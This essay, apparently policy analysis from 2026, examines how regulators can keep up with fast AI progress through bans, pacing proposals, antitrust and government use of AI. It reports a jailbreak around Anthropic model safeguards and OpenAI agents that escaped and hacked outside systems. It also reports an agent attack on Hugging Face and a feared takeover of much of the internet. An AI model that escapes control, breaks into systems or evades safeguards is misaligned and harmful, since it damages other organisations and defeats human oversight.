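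The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way around the models' safeguards that let people search software for security flaws. Anthropic replied that the problem was minor and that competing models such as GPT-5.5 had it too. Albergotti and Smith (2026) report in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* that the government let some American companies use Mythos again two weeks later. Parekh (2026) writes in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that the models were off the market for 20 days in all.

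This shows that a government can stop an AI product within days if it already has a broad enough power and the product runs on one company's computers. But people also have to understand a failure to correct it, and the directive came with little documentation. If Anthropic was right about its competitors, the order left the same danger in place elsewhere. Winter and Bullock had warned two months earlier that an unprepared government might eventually regulate harshly or incompetently.

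The response to OpenAI's escaped agents was gentler. On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord that President Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a one-page pact that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, mentions possible future laws only vaguely, and otherwise leaves the companies to police themselves. That day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began to hack outside systems.

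The US government took Anthropic's models off the market within days over a flaw that Anthropic considered minor, but it responded to actual break-ins by OpenAI's agents with a voluntary pact, two months after OpenAI first disclosed them. The difference probably has more to do with what officials wanted to do, since it can't be explained by how fast the government is able to act.

Voters got a chance to respond in November's congressional elections, where AI was a newly prominent issue. The Democrats won both houses, and the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. The newsletter Transformer judged that AI decided few races, but that campaign groups in favour of AI safety did well and strong legislation had become much more likely. Jedlička expects public resistance, of which voting is the mildest form, to slow AI down.

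Luckily, the elections came about three months after the public learned of OpenAI's incidents. If the news had come out in December, voters would have waited almost two years for the next congressional elections. At METR's doubling time, a wait that long would produce close to the 64-fold gap in the table. The new Congress does not meet until January 2027, and any law it passes will normally need President Trump's signature.

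### Slowing AI down

The other way to close the gap is to lengthen d. In his September essay, Amodei asked companies to do this for two reasons. AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face showed what a misaligned group of agents might do. He worried that within six to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet.

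Amodei also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, so they can check its safety practices and report incidents. This could shorten the first part of the lag. An evaluator inside OpenAI might have reported its agents' break-ins within days instead of months.

Parekh reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei on the day the essay appeared. Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the new name of xAI). According to the Associated Press, they allege that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

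Antitrust law has a good purpose here, since companies that agree to make less of something usually do it to raise prices. It also protects the competition that gives customers leverage in Hanson's argument. But it makes it legally risky for companies to slow down together, even when the danger is real. The four companies being sued for supporting a slowdown also face a lawsuit to block further development of the most advanced models. Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed that suit in November against the four and Meta, Claims Journal reports.

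At the end of November, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. The company had also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Amodei calls this a very substantial delay in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026).

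*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) both use the AI Futures Project's model of takeoff to estimate how much time such measures would gain. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates the time gained by limiting how much computing power companies may use to make AI more capable.

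| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay in one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later (Lifland); superintelligence arrives 37 days later (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence arrives 126 days later (Gould and Bostock) |
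| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | The intelligence explosion comes about a year later (Larsen and Dean) |

The six-week delay gains so little because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, and the postponed run can start with better methods. Waiting periods have a similar weakness because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is a little too low. All these figures depend on uncertain models from people who favour a slowdown, and the two sets of estimates for waiting periods are not independent.

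Some of the benefits also can't be measured by the two or three days of delay. If six weeks of work makes Anthropic's models much harder to steal, a longer slowdown later becomes less dangerous, which is what Christiano wants. But the delay gives governments almost no extra time. In the same year, the EU postponed its first duties for high-risk AI systems by 16 months.

A company can't wait much longer on its own without losing its lead. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If American developers paused development for the full length of that lead while the rules caught up, a 64-fold gap would shrink to between eightfold and 23-fold. Lifland therefore thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. Amodei also wants international coordination, but he considers a pause infeasible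 and undesirable.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested common limits on pretraining progress until researchers reach a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. This is attractive because it would hold back capability until correction caught up, however long that took. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but think other limits would work better, partly because companies could game a measure of how well a model predicts text. For example, a very capable model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it was. Pachocki notes that such a limit would also miss advances outside pretraining.

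### Can institutions use AI to keep up?

Governments could also shorten L by using AI. Britain has tested a tool called Consult, which sorts the public's responses to proposed rules into themes. A Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures drew over 2,000 responses, and Consult's results closely matched those of officials who read them. This is a good use of AI because officials can check a sample of its work and still decide what to do.

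Speeding up research and drafting solves only part of the problem. Suppose a rule takes 24 months: six for research and drafting, and 18 for debate, votes and time for companies to comply. If AI makes the research and drafting ten times as fast, the total falls to 18.6 months. With a doubling time of four months, the gap shrinks from a factor of 64 to a factor of 25, but remains large.

A government can pass laws faster if it leaves out some of the debate. The United Arab Emirates announced in 2025 that it would use AI to draft laws and suggest changes to them, and expected this to speed up lawmaking by up to 70%. The country has no elected parliament that can reject a law. In a democracy, much of the delay comes from giving people time to object, which is one way they influence laws.

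AI is also weakest at some of the work regulators need most. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new ways to evaluate AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They may well improve, but for now a regulator could more safely use them to search incident reports than to decide which dangers matter.

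Governments can also go wrong by adopting AI too quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a New York City chatbot that told businesses to break the law, apparently because nobody had tested it enough. But they warn that if governments adopt AI too slowly, people will turn to private chatbots for help with taxes and welfare, and those are less accountable to the public.

Whether AI restores human control depends largely on whether officials can still understand and reject what it produces. Suppose an agency's AI drafts a rule in an hour, but an official needs four weeks to study the evidence behind it. The agency can issue one rule every four weeks with the official understanding each one. If it wants a rule every week, the official has to skip three quarters of the evidence or trust another AI to check it. The second AI may come from a company the agency regulates, and it may make the same mistakes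 as the first.

People can keep some control when AI changes quickly by deciding in advance what should trigger a response, as stock exchanges do with circuit breakers. A law could, for example, require a company to suspend an agent as soon as it enters another firm's systems without permission. Legislators would have time to debate such a rule, and software could apply it in seconds. This works for dangers that somebody has already anticipated. For new ones, an agency that wanted to keep pace with AI would have to let its own AI write the rules as well as apply them. The rules might then keep up, but they would change too quickly for the officials to follow.
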